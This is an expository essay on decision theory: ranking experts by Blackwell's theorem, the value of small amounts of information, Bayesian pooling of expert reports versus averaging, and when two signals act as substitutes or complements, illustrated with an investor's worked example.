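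Ahmed and Salow question whether people always know exactly what they have learned. They imagine someone glancing at a clock with one hand and 60 unmarked positions. She can place the hand only to within one position, so if it points to 53, she learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, so her probability for "even" rises to two thirds whenever the true position is odd. Likewise, her probability for "odd" rises to two thirds whenever the true position is even. Suppose she can pay 60 cents for a bet that pays $1 if the position is odd, or for one that pays $1 if it is even. After looking she would always buy the losing bet, so she should prefer not to look. Ahmed and Salow acknowledge that philosophers dispute this account of what someone learns from a glance. The problem hardly arises when an expert says "for" or "against", though it might when an expert gives a hedged, unclear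 answer.

### Ranking experts for every decision

A is worth at least as much as B in every row of the table, and would be with any other payoffs. Suppose an assistant passes on A's "for" three times in four and otherwise says "against". He then says "for" to 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6 of good projects and 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.3 of bad ones. These are B's rates, so B's report is a garbling of A's. An investor with access to A could use the assistant to do as well as she would with B, so she can't be worse off with A.

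The statistician David Blackwell showed that this is the only way for one expert to be at least as good as another in every decision. His theorem says that the following three conditions on experts X and Y are equivalent:

1. Every Bayesian decision maker, whatever her prior, actions and payoffs, expects at least as much with X's report as with Y's.
2. Y's report is a garbling of X's.
3. For any way of choosing actions on the basis of Y's report, there is a way of choosing them on the basis of X's, perhaps with some randomizing, that gives each action the same probability in each state.

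Condition 2 implies condition 3 because she can do the assistant's randomizing herself. Condition 3 implies condition 1 because expected payoffs depend only on how probable each action is in each state. The hard step is proving that condition 1 implies condition 2. Blackwell proved this for two states in *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) and left the general case open. His *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) gave a proof that also covers experts with infinitely many possible reports.

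When there are two states and each expert can make one of two reports, Blackwell's 1951 paper gives a quick test for ranking the experts. Starting from a prior of 0.5, each expert's reports would produce two possible posteriors. X ranks above Y if both of Y's posteriors lie between X's.

| Expert | Posterior after "against" | Posterior after "for" |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.250 | 0.667 |
| B | 0.364 | 0.667 |
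| E | 0.357 | 0.833 |

A's posteriors enclose B's. E's posteriors also enclose B's, but by a small margin at the lower end. QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* gives the general version of this test, in which the better expert's posteriors are more spread out around the same average.

Whether A or E is worth more depends on the prior, because their intervals overlap but neither contains the other. At a prior of 0.4, only E's "for" is strong enough to make her invest, so E is worth 11 and A is worth nothing. At 0.8, A is worth 2 because its "against" is strong enough to stop her from investing, while E's is not, so E is worth nothing.

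Experts are even harder to rank when there are three states. Blackwell considers an expert who says "for" with probability 0, 1/2 and 1 in the three states. This expert ranks above one with probabilities 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, but not above one with 0.4, 0.51 and 0.6, even though the last seems almost useless. To see why, suppose the middle state has probability 1/2 and the outer two 1/4 each, and someone is offered an even bet on the middle state. Whatever the first expert says, her probability for that state stays at exactly 1/2. The last expert's report changes it very slightly, which is enough to make the report worth something to her.

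### When a little information is worth nothing

Suppose the investor at 0.4 can buy any level of accuracy from a symmetric expert who is right with probability $q$. His report is worth $130q-90$ if that is positive and 0 otherwise, so it is worthless until he is right about 69% of the time, and each further percentage point is worth 1.3. She should buy perfect accuracy if he charges less than 0.8 for each percentage point above 50%, and nothing if he charges more.

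Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1984 that, under certain conditions, the first small amount of information has a marginal value of zero. In *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*, Chade and Schlee (2001) explain that the probability of each report must change smoothly as information increases from nothing, and the best action after each report must move smoothly away from the one the decision maker would choose with no information. They note that, among other consequences, demand for information jumps as its price changes and nobody buys it in small quantities.

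The result also holds for people who can adjust their actions in small steps. De Lara and Gossner consider a woman deciding how much insurance to buy. She learns that her probability of a loss is higher or lower than she thought by a small amount $\varepsilon$. If her risk is so low that she buys no insurance, news this small is worth nothing. If she does buy insurance, she changes her cover by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon$, but her old cover was already nearly right, so the value of the news is proportional only to $\varepsilon^2$. The value is proportional to $\varepsilon$ only when she is undecided between no insurance and a substantial policy.

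The investor with a prior of 0.6 is undecided in this sense. Each percentage point of a symmetric expert's accuracy above 50%, starting with the first, is worth 1.2 to her. Another exception, which Chade and Schlee illustrate, is information that is rarely available but conclusive when it is. Suppose an expert finds proof of quality in 1% of good projects and otherwise reports nothing. At a prior of 0.4, his report is worth 0.4 × 0.01 × 100 = 0.4. Doubling his rate of success would double the value, because he would find proof twice as often and each proof would still be conclusive.

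Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, argues that the result depends on how the amount of information is measured. He uses the average distance the posterior moves from the prior, with large movements weighted more than proportionally. Many different reports contain the same amount of information by this measure. If the decision maker gets the most useful of them for her decision, the first small amount of information always has positive value, and further amounts never add more than earlier ones did. If she gets the least useful, the first small amount is almost always worthless. For the investor at 0.4, the best small amount is a report like the rare proof, which usually barely changes her belief and occasionally raises it well past 0.6. Chade and Schlee had shown that merely changing the units of information can't remove the jump in demand.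 Whitmeyer changes more than the units, because he lets the decision maker choose the kind of report as well as the amount.

### Which changes to a decision make information more valuable

Let $V(p)$ be the investor's expected payoff from her best action when her probability is $p$. It is 0 up to $p = 0.6$ and $250p-150$ above that, so its graph is two straight lines that meet at 0.6. The value of a report is the average of $V$ over her possible posteriors, minus $V$ at her prior. A report has value only if some of her possible posteriors are below 0.6 and others are above it. Otherwise they all lie on the same line, and the average of $V$ equals $V$ at her prior.

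Whitmeyer (2026) uses this in *Making Information More Valuable* to compare decisions. A change to a decision makes every report at least as valuable as before, at every prior, if and only if the new $V$ minus the old $V$ is convex, meaning that its graph never bends downward. Doubling all the payoffs meets this condition, leaving the threshold at 0.6 and doubling every value in the table. The condition does not hold if the loss on a bad project is cut from 150 to 100. The threshold then falls to 0.5, which raises A's value at a prior of 0.4 from 0 to 8 but lowers it at 0.8 from 2 to 0.

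Adding the pilot doesn't make A's report more valuable at every prior either. It made his report useful at 0.4, but at 0.6 it cuts the report's value from 24 to 16, because she now has a reasonable choice there without him. Suppose that instead of the pilot she gets the option to buy the whole project, which gains 200 if it is good and loses 500 if it is bad. Buying is best above 0.78, where she would previously have invested the ordinary amount. This option raises the value of A's report at a prior of 0.7 from 13 to 27, and it doesn't lower the value of any report at any prior. Whitmeyer calls a new action *refining* if it is best at some beliefs and a single existing action was previously best at all of them. He proves that adding one useful action makes information more valuable at every prior if and only if the action is refining. The pilot isn't refining, because it is best at some beliefs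 where she would have stayed out and at others where she would have invested.

Removing actions can make a particular report more valuable at a particular prior, as removing the pilot would at a prior of 0.6. According to Whitmeyer, it can't make information more valuable for every report and prior unless it removes every action that was ever uniquely best, which in effect creates a new decision.

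His main example is an insurer deciding which treatments to cover for an injured hand, which may be sprained, broken, or broken with the bone out of place. The doctor can already put on a cast or do nothing. Surgery is best only when she is confident that the bone is out of place, and covering it makes diagnostic information at least as valuable to her as before. Covering exercises, which are a tolerable choice when she is unsure, can make that information less valuable. If a sprain and a break seem equally likely, any information helps her choose between a cast and doing nothing. But once she can also prescribe exercises, a test that would shift her beliefs only a little is no longer worth doing.

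## How should two independent reports be combined with the prior?

An investor who hears both A and B needs to know how likely each pair of reports is in each state. This is easiest to work out under *conditional independence*, which means that once the state is fixed, one expert's report says nothing about the other's. The probability of a pair is then the product of two numbers she already has:

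$$P(r_A,r_B\mid\text{good})=P(r_A\mid\text{good})\,P(r_B\mid\text{good})$$

The same holds for "bad". Putting both products into Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(\text{good}\mid r_A,r_B)}{P(\text{bad}\mid r_A,r_B)}=\frac{P(\text{good})}{P(\text{bad})}\times\frac{P(r_A\mid\text{good})}{P(r_A\mid\text{bad})}\times\frac{P(r_B\mid\text{good})}{P(r_B\mid\text{bad})}$$

Her posterior odds are her prior odds times both likelihood ratios. The reporting distributions from the first section give the following results for the four possible pairs of reports.

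| A says | B says | Probability of this pair | Posterior odds | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For | For | 0.264 | 2/3 × 2 × 2 = 8/3 | 0.727 |
| For | Against | 0.296 | 2/3 × 2 × 4/7 = 16/21 | 0.432 |
| Against | For | 0.156 | 2/3 × 1/3 × 2 = 4/9 | 0.308 |
| Against | Against | 0.284 | 2/3 × 1/3 × 4/7 = 8/63 | 0.113 |

Conditionally independent reports can still be related, because both experts respond to the quality of the project. When A says "for", the probability that B will say it too rises from 0.42 to 0.47. Conditional independence rules out only other links between the reports, such as a misleading brochure that both experts have read.

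The investor can also update in stages. A's "for" takes her odds from 2/3 to 4/3, and she can use 4/3 as her prior odds when she hears B. She would get the same result if she heard B first, because the order of multiplication doesn't matter. Some authors take logarithms so that they can add instead of multiply. In *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2026), for example, the decision maker adds each expert's log-odds contribution to the log-odds of the prior.

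When A reports "for" and B reports "against", she ends up slightly above her prior of 0.4. When they swap reports, she ends up well below it, because A's "against" is stronger evidence than B's. Opposite reports cancel exactly if the experts are symmetric and equally reliable, so only the difference between the numbers on each side matters. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, give the example of jurors who are each right 80% of the time. A vote of 10 to 0 is then as strong evidence as a vote of 1,010 to 1,000.

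### What the pair is worth

The investor's probability that the project is good exceeds her threshold of 0.6 only if both experts endorse it, so she invests only in that case. The chance that the project is good and both endorse it is 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.192, and the chance that it is bad and both endorse it is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.072. Her expected payoff is therefore 0.192 × 100 − 0.072 × 150 = 8.4. The two reports together are worth 8.4 to her, but either one alone is worth 0 because a single endorsement would not lead her to invest.

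A double endorsement works like a "for" from one stricter expert, who endorses 48% of good projects and 12% of bad ones. E, the hard-to-please expert, has a similar record, endorsing 50% of good projects and 10% of bad ones, and is worth 11.

She can buy the opinions one at a time. If A says "against", her probability will stay at or below 0.308 whatever B says, so she has no reason to ask him. If A says "for", her probability rises to 0.571 and B's report is worth 15 to her, because a second "for" would be enough to convince her. Suppose A charges 3 and B charges 5. If she hires both at the start, her expected gain is only 0.4. If she asks A first and asks B only after a "for", which happens 56% of the time, her expected fees fall from 8 to 5.8 and her expected gain rises to 2.6.

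### Experts who announce probabilities

Now suppose that A and B each announce a posterior instead of a one-word report, and that both started from the investor's prior of 0.4. After favorable evidence each announces 0.571, or odds of 4/3. Those odds are the prior odds times the expert's likelihood ratio, so multiplying the two announcements together would include the prior odds twice. She has to divide by them once. If $a$ and $b$ are the announced probabilities and $p$ is the shared prior,

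$$\text{posterior odds}=\frac{a}{1-a}\times\frac{b}{1-b}\div\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here that is 4/3 × 4/3 ÷ 2/3 = 8/3, or 0.727 as before. With $n$ experts she would divide $n-1$ times. *The Surprising Benefits of Base Rate Neglect in Robust Aggregation* (2024) derives the same result in probabilities:

$$P(\text{good}\mid a,b)=\frac{ab/p}{ab/p+(1-a)(1-b)/(1-p)}$$

If the investor forgot to divide, she would get 0.64. Counting the prior twice makes the answer too low when the prior is below one half and too high when it is above. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, give the correct formula but say that plain multiplication gives too high an answer when the prior is 0.3, although by their own formula the answer is too low.

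If the experts announce probabilities and are conditionally independent, the decision maker needs only the prior and the announcements to combine their reports, as Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky (2018) point out in *Robust Forecast Aggregation*. She doesn't have to know how often each expert announces each figure, because a Bayesian expert's announcement already takes his likelihood ratio into account.

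However, the same two reports can support opposite conclusions, depending on the prior. Suppose both experts report 0.5. If their prior was 0.2, each found evidence for the project with a likelihood ratio of 4, and combining that evidence gives 0.8. If their prior was 0.8, each found equally strong evidence against the project, and combining it gives 0.2. Someone who doesn't know the prior can't tell which case applies.

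If the experts started from different priors, the investor has to take out each expert's own. She divides his announced odds by his prior odds to recover his likelihood ratio, then multiplies her own prior odds by both ratios:

$$\text{posterior odds}=\text{her prior odds}\times\frac{\text{A's announced odds}}{\text{A's prior odds}}\times\frac{\text{B's announced odds}}{\text{B's prior odds}}$$

The investor needs to know each expert's prior, even if she disagrees with it. Suppose B started from 0.5, so that his favorable evidence leads him to announce 0.667 instead of 0.571. The investor still arrives at 0.727 if she knows his prior, but she arrives at 0.8 if she assumes he started from 0.4 like everyone else.

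Easwaran and colleagues use a *break-even point*, the reported probability that a listener would treat as no evidence either way. A Bayesian expert's break-even point is his prior, but a listener can also set it to correct for an expert's temperament. Their example is a basketball fan who is too optimistic about his team. If the listener sets his break-even point at 0.6, she learns nothing when he says 0.6 and lowers her own estimate when he says 0.5. This has the same effect as adding an imaginary pessimist who always says 0.4.

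### A rare trait and two positive tests

Piccione and Rubinstein pose a problem in which dividing by the prior greatly changes the answer. One newborn in a hundred has a certain genetic trait. The trait is present in 70% of newborns who test positive on one screening test and in 20% of those who test positive on another. The tests are conditionally independent, and a newborn tests positive on both. How likely is it that this newborn has the trait?

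The answer is 98.3%, far above what most people said when Piccione and Rubinstein surveyed them. Each predictive value is the posterior of someone who started from the 1% base rate and saw one positive result, so the rule for announced probabilities applies. The odds are 7/3 after one test and 1/4 after the other, and the prior odds are 1/99:

$$\frac{7}{3}\times\frac{1}{4}\div\frac{1}{99}=57.75,\qquad\frac{57.75}{58.75}=0.983$$

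Counting cases makes the result easier to understand. Take a million newborns, 10,000 of whom have the trait, and suppose for simplicity that both tests catch all of them, which doesn't affect the answer. The 70% test must then have about 4,290 false positives, and the 20% test must have 40,000, or about 4% of the 990,000 newborns without the trait. Conditional independence means that the 20% test also wrongly flags about 4% of the 4,290 whom the other test wrongly flagged, which is about 173 newborns. So about 10,173 newborns are positive on both tests, and 10,000 of them have the trait.

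When a state is rare, even a modest posterior requires strong evidence. A positive result with a predictive value of 20% still leaves an 80% chance of a false alarm, but raising the probability from 1% to 20% takes a likelihood ratio of about 25. The other test has a likelihood ratio of 231, so two positives together are very strong evidence. The same predictive values would mean less if the trait were more common. With a base rate of 10%, two positives would give a probability of 84%. With a base rate of 20%, the weaker test would be uninformative and two positives would give 70%.

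Two positive results are stronger evidence for a rarer trait only if the tests' predictive values stay fixed, because the tests then need higher likelihood ratios to achieve those values. If the same tests, with likelihood ratios of 231 and about 25, were used where only one newborn in 10,000 has the trait, two positives would give a probability of 36%.

Piccione and Rubinstein suggest that courts face the same problem when two independent clues, each unpersuasive alone, point to the same suspect. This holds arithmetically, provided that each clue alone raises the probability of guilt far above a very low prior.

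### Morris's multiplicative rule

Morris's *Combining Expert Judgments* proves that a decision maker should multiply a calibrated expert's probability distribution for an unknown continuous quantity by her own prior, then rescale the result so that the total probability is 1. When there are several experts, she uses a composite distribution that captures the joint information in their judgments, and treats it as if it came from one calibrated expert.

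The rule doesn't divide by a shared prior, so it can count the decision maker's information twice if the expert has already used it. If A starts from the decision maker's prior of 0.4 and announces 0.571, she should adopt his figure, but multiplying his odds by hers gives 0.471. If he had started from 0.5 with the same evidence, he would have announced 0.667, and multiplying would correctly give 0.571.

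*Calibration and the Aggregation of Probabilities* objects that the rule leaves the decision maker no way to express how her own assessment depends on the expert's. She can fix this by calibrating the expert properly, but then she has to work out the complicated likelihoods that Morris wanted to spare her.

In 1983, Morris also tried to derive a rule from axioms. *Comments on Some Axioms for Combining Expert Judgments* shows that his axioms contradict each other. *Another Look at an Axiomatic Approach to Expert Resolution* attributes the contradiction to one axiom, which makes the results for discrete and continuous quantities conflict. These objections don't affect the product rule for A and B, which needs only Bayes' rule and conditional independence.

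### Multiplying or averaging

Philosophers discuss a similar problem in which two people learn each other's *credences*, or degrees of belief expressed as probabilities. A popular answer is that people who consider each other equally reliable should average their credences. Easwaran and colleagues argue that the two people should instead multiply their odds, a rule they call Upco, short for "updating on the credences of others". The earliest statement of the rule they know of is in an 1857 article by George Boole. Upco is the same as the rule for announced probabilities when the shared prior is one half, because the prior odds are then 1 and dividing by them changes nothing.

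They present Upco as a shortcut for Bayes' rule, which they think gives the right answer but requires a probability for everything another person might say. With two propositions and two other people who state their credences in tenths, there are already more than 300,000 combinations. Upco agrees with Bayes' rule if the other person's chance of announcing a credence $q$ is proportional to $q$ when the proposition is true and to $1-q$ when it is false. An announcement of 0.9 is then nine times as likely when the proposition is true as when it is false.

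Upco can make both people more confident, or less confident, than either was at first, which Easwaran and colleagues call *synergy*. They borrow an example from the philosopher David Christensen, in which a doctor is 97% confident that she has the right dose of a drug and learns that an equally qualified colleague, working independently, is 96% confident in the same dose. Averaging would lower her confidence to 96.5%. Upco raises it to 99.9%, since the two doctors are very unlikely to have arrived at the same wrong dose. Even without Upco's exact formula, the colleague's report should raise her confidence, however high it already was, if he is more likely to say 96% when the dose is right than when it is wrong, because the report then has a likelihood ratio above 1.

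*Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) draws on a result by the philosopher Franz Dietrich to explain that, for opinions about objective chances, Upco in effect adds the other person's evidence to one's own. Tammet and colleagues describe two people who start with no view about a system's failure rate and each test it on 20 tasks. One sees 12 failures and the other sees 18. Multiplying their probability distributions gives the belief that someone would hold after seeing 30 failures in 40 tasks. This is right only if the two people used different tasks, because the evidence from any shared task would be counted twice.

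Agreement is not always new evidence, though. Easwaran and colleagues imagine three friends in Southern California who each give an 80% chance of sun on Saturday, only because it is sunny there 80% of the time. Plain Upco would raise this to 98.5%. Dividing the combined odds by the shared prior odds twice, once for each extra friend, keeps the probability at 80%. In another of their examples, three people agree on 70%, then two of them gather evidence separately and both move to 80%. The third should then move to 87%.

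For the investor, averaging is a costly mistake. The table compares it with the correct posteriors when A and B announce probabilities.

| A announces | B announces | Average | Correct posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.571 | 0.571 | 0.571 | 0.727 |
| 0.571 | 0.276 | 0.424 | 0.432 |
| 0.182 | 0.571 | 0.377 | 0.308 |
| 0.182 | 0.276 | 0.229 | 0.113 |

The average is nearly right in the second row, where the experts disagree, and furthest off where they agree. No average of two numbers below 0.6, weighted or not, can be above 0.6, so an investor who averages will never invest and will lose the whole 8.4.

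Averaging also conflicts with how she treats each expert alone. She would adopt either expert's announcement as her own probability if she heard only that one. Suppose she also plans to average when she hears both. Her expected posterior after hearing $a$ must equal $a$, for the reason given earlier: the average of her possible posteriors is always her current probability. If that posterior is the average of $a$ and $b$, the expected value of $b$ given $a$ must be $a$. By the same reasoning, the expected value of $a$ given $b$ must be $b$. It follows that $E[ab]=E[a^2]=E[b^2]$, and so

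$$E[(a-b)^2]=E[a^2]-2E[ab]+E[b^2]=0$$

The two experts would never disagree. The proof works for any positive weights that add up to 1.

Another objection to averaging is that the result depends on the order in which people speak. Easwaran and colleagues give the example of someone with a credence of 0.3 who meets two people whose credences are 0.5 and 0.8. She ends at 0.6 if she meets them in that order, at 0.525 in the reverse order, and at 0.533 if she meets them together. Upco gives 0.63 in all three cases.

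Pettigrew and Weisberg (2025) argue for Upco in *Jeffrey Pooling*. A reader who is 40% confident that a candidate will win learns that a columnist is 80% confident. Upco moves her to 73%, and averaging moves her to 60%. She adjusts her other beliefs to fit, then reads another columnist on a different race. They prove that, among rules that meet four conditions, only Upco always leaves her with the same beliefs whichever column she reads first. The conditions are that her new credence rises with her old one, that it does not jump when a credence changes slightly, that swapping the two people's credences makes no difference, and that two credences of 0.5 combine to 0.5.

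They acknowledge that these conditions don't always hold. For instance, swapping the reports should matter if one person is better informed. They treat exceptions to the last condition as rare, but any shared prior other than one half is an exception. The two experts who both moved from 0.2 to 0.5, for example, together justify 0.8. Such shared base rates are common in medicine and investment. Dividing by the shared prior odds accounts for them, and the result still doesn't depend on the order of the reports.

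### When averaging is right

Averaging is correct when the two numbers describe alternative cases and only one case applies. In an example from Tammet and colleagues, someone asks a question about "Cambridge" without saying which one. A claim has a 30% chance of being true if they mean the city in England and an 80% chance if they mean the one in Massachusetts. If both readings are equally likely, the claim's probability is the average, 55%. Multiplying would be wrong because the numbers aren't two pieces of evidence about the same case.

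This also weakens a standard objection to averaging. Easwaran and colleagues describe two people about to watch two coin tosses. One thinks each coin has a 1/3 chance of landing heads, the other thinks 2/3, and both consider the tosses independent. If they average their probabilities for the four possible outcomes, the tosses are no longer independent under the averaged probabilities, because heads on one coin raises the probability of heads on the other from 1/2 to 5/9. Easwaran and colleagues count this as a fault. But someone who is sure that one of the two people is right about both coins, and has no idea which, should reason this way. Heads on the first toss makes the person who said 2/3 twice as likely as the other to be right, so the probability of heads on the second is 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 5/9.

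Weatherson (2021), in *Mixing Expert Opinion*, takes a similar view of experts in general. What to believe after hearing two experts depends on how they are related, as well as on your willingness to defer to each.

Averaging sometimes leads to the right choice even when it gives the wrong probability. Tammet and colleagues prove that the average of two probabilities is above one half exactly when Upco's result is. Someone whose prior and action threshold are both one half can therefore average two independent experts' probabilities and always choose correctly, even when the average gives her the wrong level of confidence. This guarantee does not apply to the investor, whose prior is 0.4 and whose threshold is 0.6.

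*Modeling Expert Judgments for Bayesian Updating* (Genest and Schervish, 1985) gives the most careful defense of a linear formula. It considers a decision maker who can specify only what she expects the experts to announce on average. If her posterior must also meet a consistency condition, Bayes' theorem leads to a weighted sum of her prior and the experts' probabilities. When the experts are conditionally independent, Genest and Schervish derive a product formula instead.

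The weighted sum is more flexible than an ordinary average because its weights don't have to lie between 0 and 1. Among all weighted sums of the investor's prior and the two announcements, the one with the smallest average squared error gives A a weight of 0.92, B 0.86 and her prior −0.78. The negative weight has roughly the same effect as dividing by the prior odds in Bayes' rule. After two endorsements the formula gives 0.705, close to the correct 0.727, and it leads her to invest in the same cases as Bayes' rule.

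## When does a second expert add nothing, and when do two tell more than their parts?

The value of 8.4 for the pair depends on A and B being conditionally independent, which their separate reporting distributions don't guarantee. Those distributions show how often each expert endorses good and bad projects, but not how often they endorse the same ones. The investor also needs their *joint reporting distribution*, which gives the probability of each pair of reports in each state.

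### Same experts, three joint distributions

Suppose first that B does no research of his own. Like the assistant described earlier, he repeats A's "for" three times in four and otherwise says "against".

| A says | B says | If good | If bad | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For | For | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.571 |
| For | Against | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.571 |
| Against | For | 0 | 0 | (never happens) |
| Against | Against | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.182 |

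Each expert's own figures are unchanged. A still says "for" to 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8 of good projects, and B to 0.6. But the investor's posterior now depends only on A's report and never reaches her threshold of 0.6, so the pair is worth 0. If she treated the experts as independent and multiplied their likelihood ratios, she would put the probability that the project is good at 0.727 after two endorsements, invest, and lose 3 on average.

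Under conditional independence, the posteriors are those of the previous section and the pair is worth 8.4.

| A says | B says | If good | If bad | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For | For | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.727 |
| For | Against | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.432 |
| Against | For | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.308 |
| Against | Against | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.113 |

Now suppose that the experts have different blind spots. A misses engineering faults and B misses accounting faults, but every bad project has a fault that at least one of them catches. They jointly endorse 60% of good projects and no bad ones.

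| A says | B says | If good | If bad | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For | For | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| For | Against | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| Against | For | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Against | Against | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.308 |

Two endorsements now prove that the project is good. The investor gains 100 whenever she gets both, so the pair is worth 0.4 × 0.6 × 100 = 24.

One rule covers all three cases. The likelihood ratio of a pair of reports is A's likelihood ratio times the likelihood ratio of B's report *given what A said*:

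$$\frac{P(r_A,r_B\mid\text{good})}{P(r_A,r_B\mid\text{bad})}=\frac{P(r_A\mid\text{good})}{P(r_A\mid\text{bad})}\times\frac{P(r_B\mid\text{good},r_A)}{P(r_B\mid\text{bad},r_A)}$$

Under conditional independence, the last factor is B's ordinary likelihood ratio. When B copies A, it is always 1, because after A's "for" B says "for" 75% of the time whether the project is good or bad. B is then *redundant*, meaning he adds nothing to A's report, whatever decision the investor faces. A redundant expert can still disagree with the first, as B does here on a fifth of good projects. In the third case, B's "against" after A's "for" has a likelihood ratio of 0.25/1, which is far stronger evidence than B's "against" alone, with its ratio of 4/7.

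### Substitutes and complements

An expert can also add nothing without being redundant. The next table gives the values of the conditionally independent pair at different priors. The last column shows how much B's report adds for an investor who already has A's.

| Prior | A alone | B alone | Both | Added by B after A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 8.4 | 8.4 |
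| 0.5 | 10 | 7.5 | 15 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 24 | 18 | 24 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 13 | 3.5 | 13.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 0 | 6.2 | 4.2 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a prior of 0.4, each expert's report has value only when the investor also has the other's. At a prior of 0.6, B's report is worth 18 on its own but adds nothing once she has A's, because it can't change the decision she would make on A's advice. If A says "for" and B says "against", her probability is 0.632 and she still invests. If A says "against" and B says "for", it is 0.5 and she still stays out.

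So the same two experts raise each other's value at one prior and lower it at another. Börgers, Hernando-Veciana and Krähmer (2013), in *When are signals complements or substitutes?*, define the terms so that they don't depend on the decision. Two experts are *substitutes* if, in every decision problem, each one's report is worth no more when the other's is available than when it isn't. They are *complements* if, in every decision problem, it is worth no less. Let $v_A$, $v_B$ and $v_{AB}$ be the values of A's report, B's report and both. Substitutes require

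$$v_A\ge v_{AB}-v_B,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad v_A+v_B\ge v_{AB}$$

in every decision, and complements require the reverse. The condition is symmetric, so A cannot lower B's value while B raises A's. The conditionally independent pair is neither, since 0 + 0 is less than 8.4 at a prior of 0.4 and 24 + 18 is more than 24 at a prior of 0.6.

Börgers and colleagues replace the task of checking every possible decision with one comparison of the kind Blackwell studied. They compare two lotteries over information, each settled by a fair coin. In the first, the decision maker hears A on heads and B on tails. In the second, she hears both experts on heads and neither on tails. The first lottery is worth half of $v_A+v_B$ and the second is worth half of $v_{AB}$. The experts are therefore substitutes exactly when the first lottery is at least as good in every decision, which by Blackwell's theorem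 means that the second is a garbling of the first. They are complements exactly when the first is a garbling of the second. For the independent pair, the first lottery is worth 0 and the second 4.2 at a prior of 0.4, but at 0.6 the first is worth 21 and the second 12, so neither is a garbling of the other.

The two reports' separate values can also add up exactly to their joint value in every decision. This happens if exactly one of the two experts, picked by chance, always finds proof of the project's quality and the other finds nothing, so such a pair meets both definitions.

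### What makes two experts substitutes

Börgers and colleagues find a simple test for the case of two states and two reports per expert, provided that each expert is informative alone. Two endorsements must be exactly as strong as the stronger single endorsement, and two rejections exactly as strong as the stronger single rejection. This means that once the investor has heard the stronger endorsement or the stronger rejection, the other expert adds nothing.

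B passes the test when he only relays A's "for". The test also allows pairs in which each expert is the better judge in one direction. E, who is hard to please, has a stronger "for" than A and a weaker "against". Suppose E never endorses a project that A rejects.

| A says | E says | If good | If bad | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For | For | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 |
| For | Against | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |
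| Against | For | 0 | 0 | (never happens) |
| Against | Against | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1/3 |

E says "for" only when A does too, so E's "for" reveals A's report and A's "against" reveals E's. Neither expert is redundant, because A's report still matters when E says "against". But for a choice between investing and staying out, hearing both experts is never worth more than hearing the better one alone.

Exact substitutes are rare, because nearly any small change in the joint distribution destroys the property. With A's and B's reporting distributions fixed, only the joint distribution in which B relays A's "for" makes them substitutes. In *Informational Substitutes*, Chen and Waggoner (2017) propose a stricter definition, under which an expert must also become less valuable as the decision maker learns *part* of what the other has to say. They conclude that only trivial cases meet it in every decision,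 meaning cases where she learns as much from any one report as from all of them. But B relaying A's "for" is a counterexample. B adds nothing after A's full report, so he can't add less after part of it. The more she knows of B's report, the less A adds, because hearing A always brings her to the same total value. The pair therefore meets the stricter definition, yet it isn't trivial, because A tells her more than B does.

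### Meaning reversal

Two experts can be complements because one of them is useless alone. Börgers and colleagues give the example of an enemy's encrypted messages and the key to the code. The earlier expert, who may be right 90% of the time or wrong 90% of the time, is a similar case. Learning his type alone doesn't change the investor's odds, but learning it along with his report multiplies them by 9 or by 1/9.

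In the purest case, the project is good if two random bits differ and bad if they match, and each expert sees one bit and reports it. Each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 in either state, so neither report alone would change the investor's belief. Together they reveal whether the project is good, and at a prior of 0.4 the pair is worth 40, as much as a perfect expert. Cryptographers use the same idea to divide a secret between two people so that neither can read it alone.

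If both experts are informative alone, the test for two states and two reports is what Börgers and colleagues call *meaning reversal*. For some state, each expert must have a report that raises its probability when heard alone, while the two reports together lower that probability or leave it at the prior. They take an example from a 1993 paper by James Dow and Gary Gorton. One analyst learns whether a technology company's chief engineer is about to leave and start a rival firm. Another learns whether the engineer's technology will succeed. The company does well if the engineer stays and the technology succeeds, but also if the engineer leaves and the technology fails, because the rival then has nothing to sell. The company does badly in the other two cases.

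Suppose the engineer stays with probability 0.6 and the technology independently succeeds with probability 0.6. The company then does well with probability 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52. Learning either that the engineer is leaving or that the technology will fail lowers this to 0.4, but learning both raises it to 1. An investor with the usual payoffs gains nothing from either analyst alone, because one piece of good news raises the probability only to 0.6, where she is undecided. The two analysts together are worth 52 to her.

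Chen and Waggoner prove that two independent bits of this kind are complements in every decision when each is 1 with the same probability, anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75. The meaning-reversal test shows that this holds for any probability strictly between 0 and 1, because there are always two reports that each point one way alone and the other way together. The analysts' facts are independent, but their reports are not conditionally independent, because once she knows that the company will do well, she can infer from the engineer's leaving that the technology will fail.

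A and B can't be complements under any joint distribution. Since A endorses 80% of good projects and B endorses 60%, at least 40% of good projects must get both endorsements. At most 30% of bad projects can get both, because B endorses no more than that. Two endorsements are therefore always good news. By the same arithmetic, at most 20% of good projects and at least 30% of bad ones get two rejections, so two rejections are always bad news.

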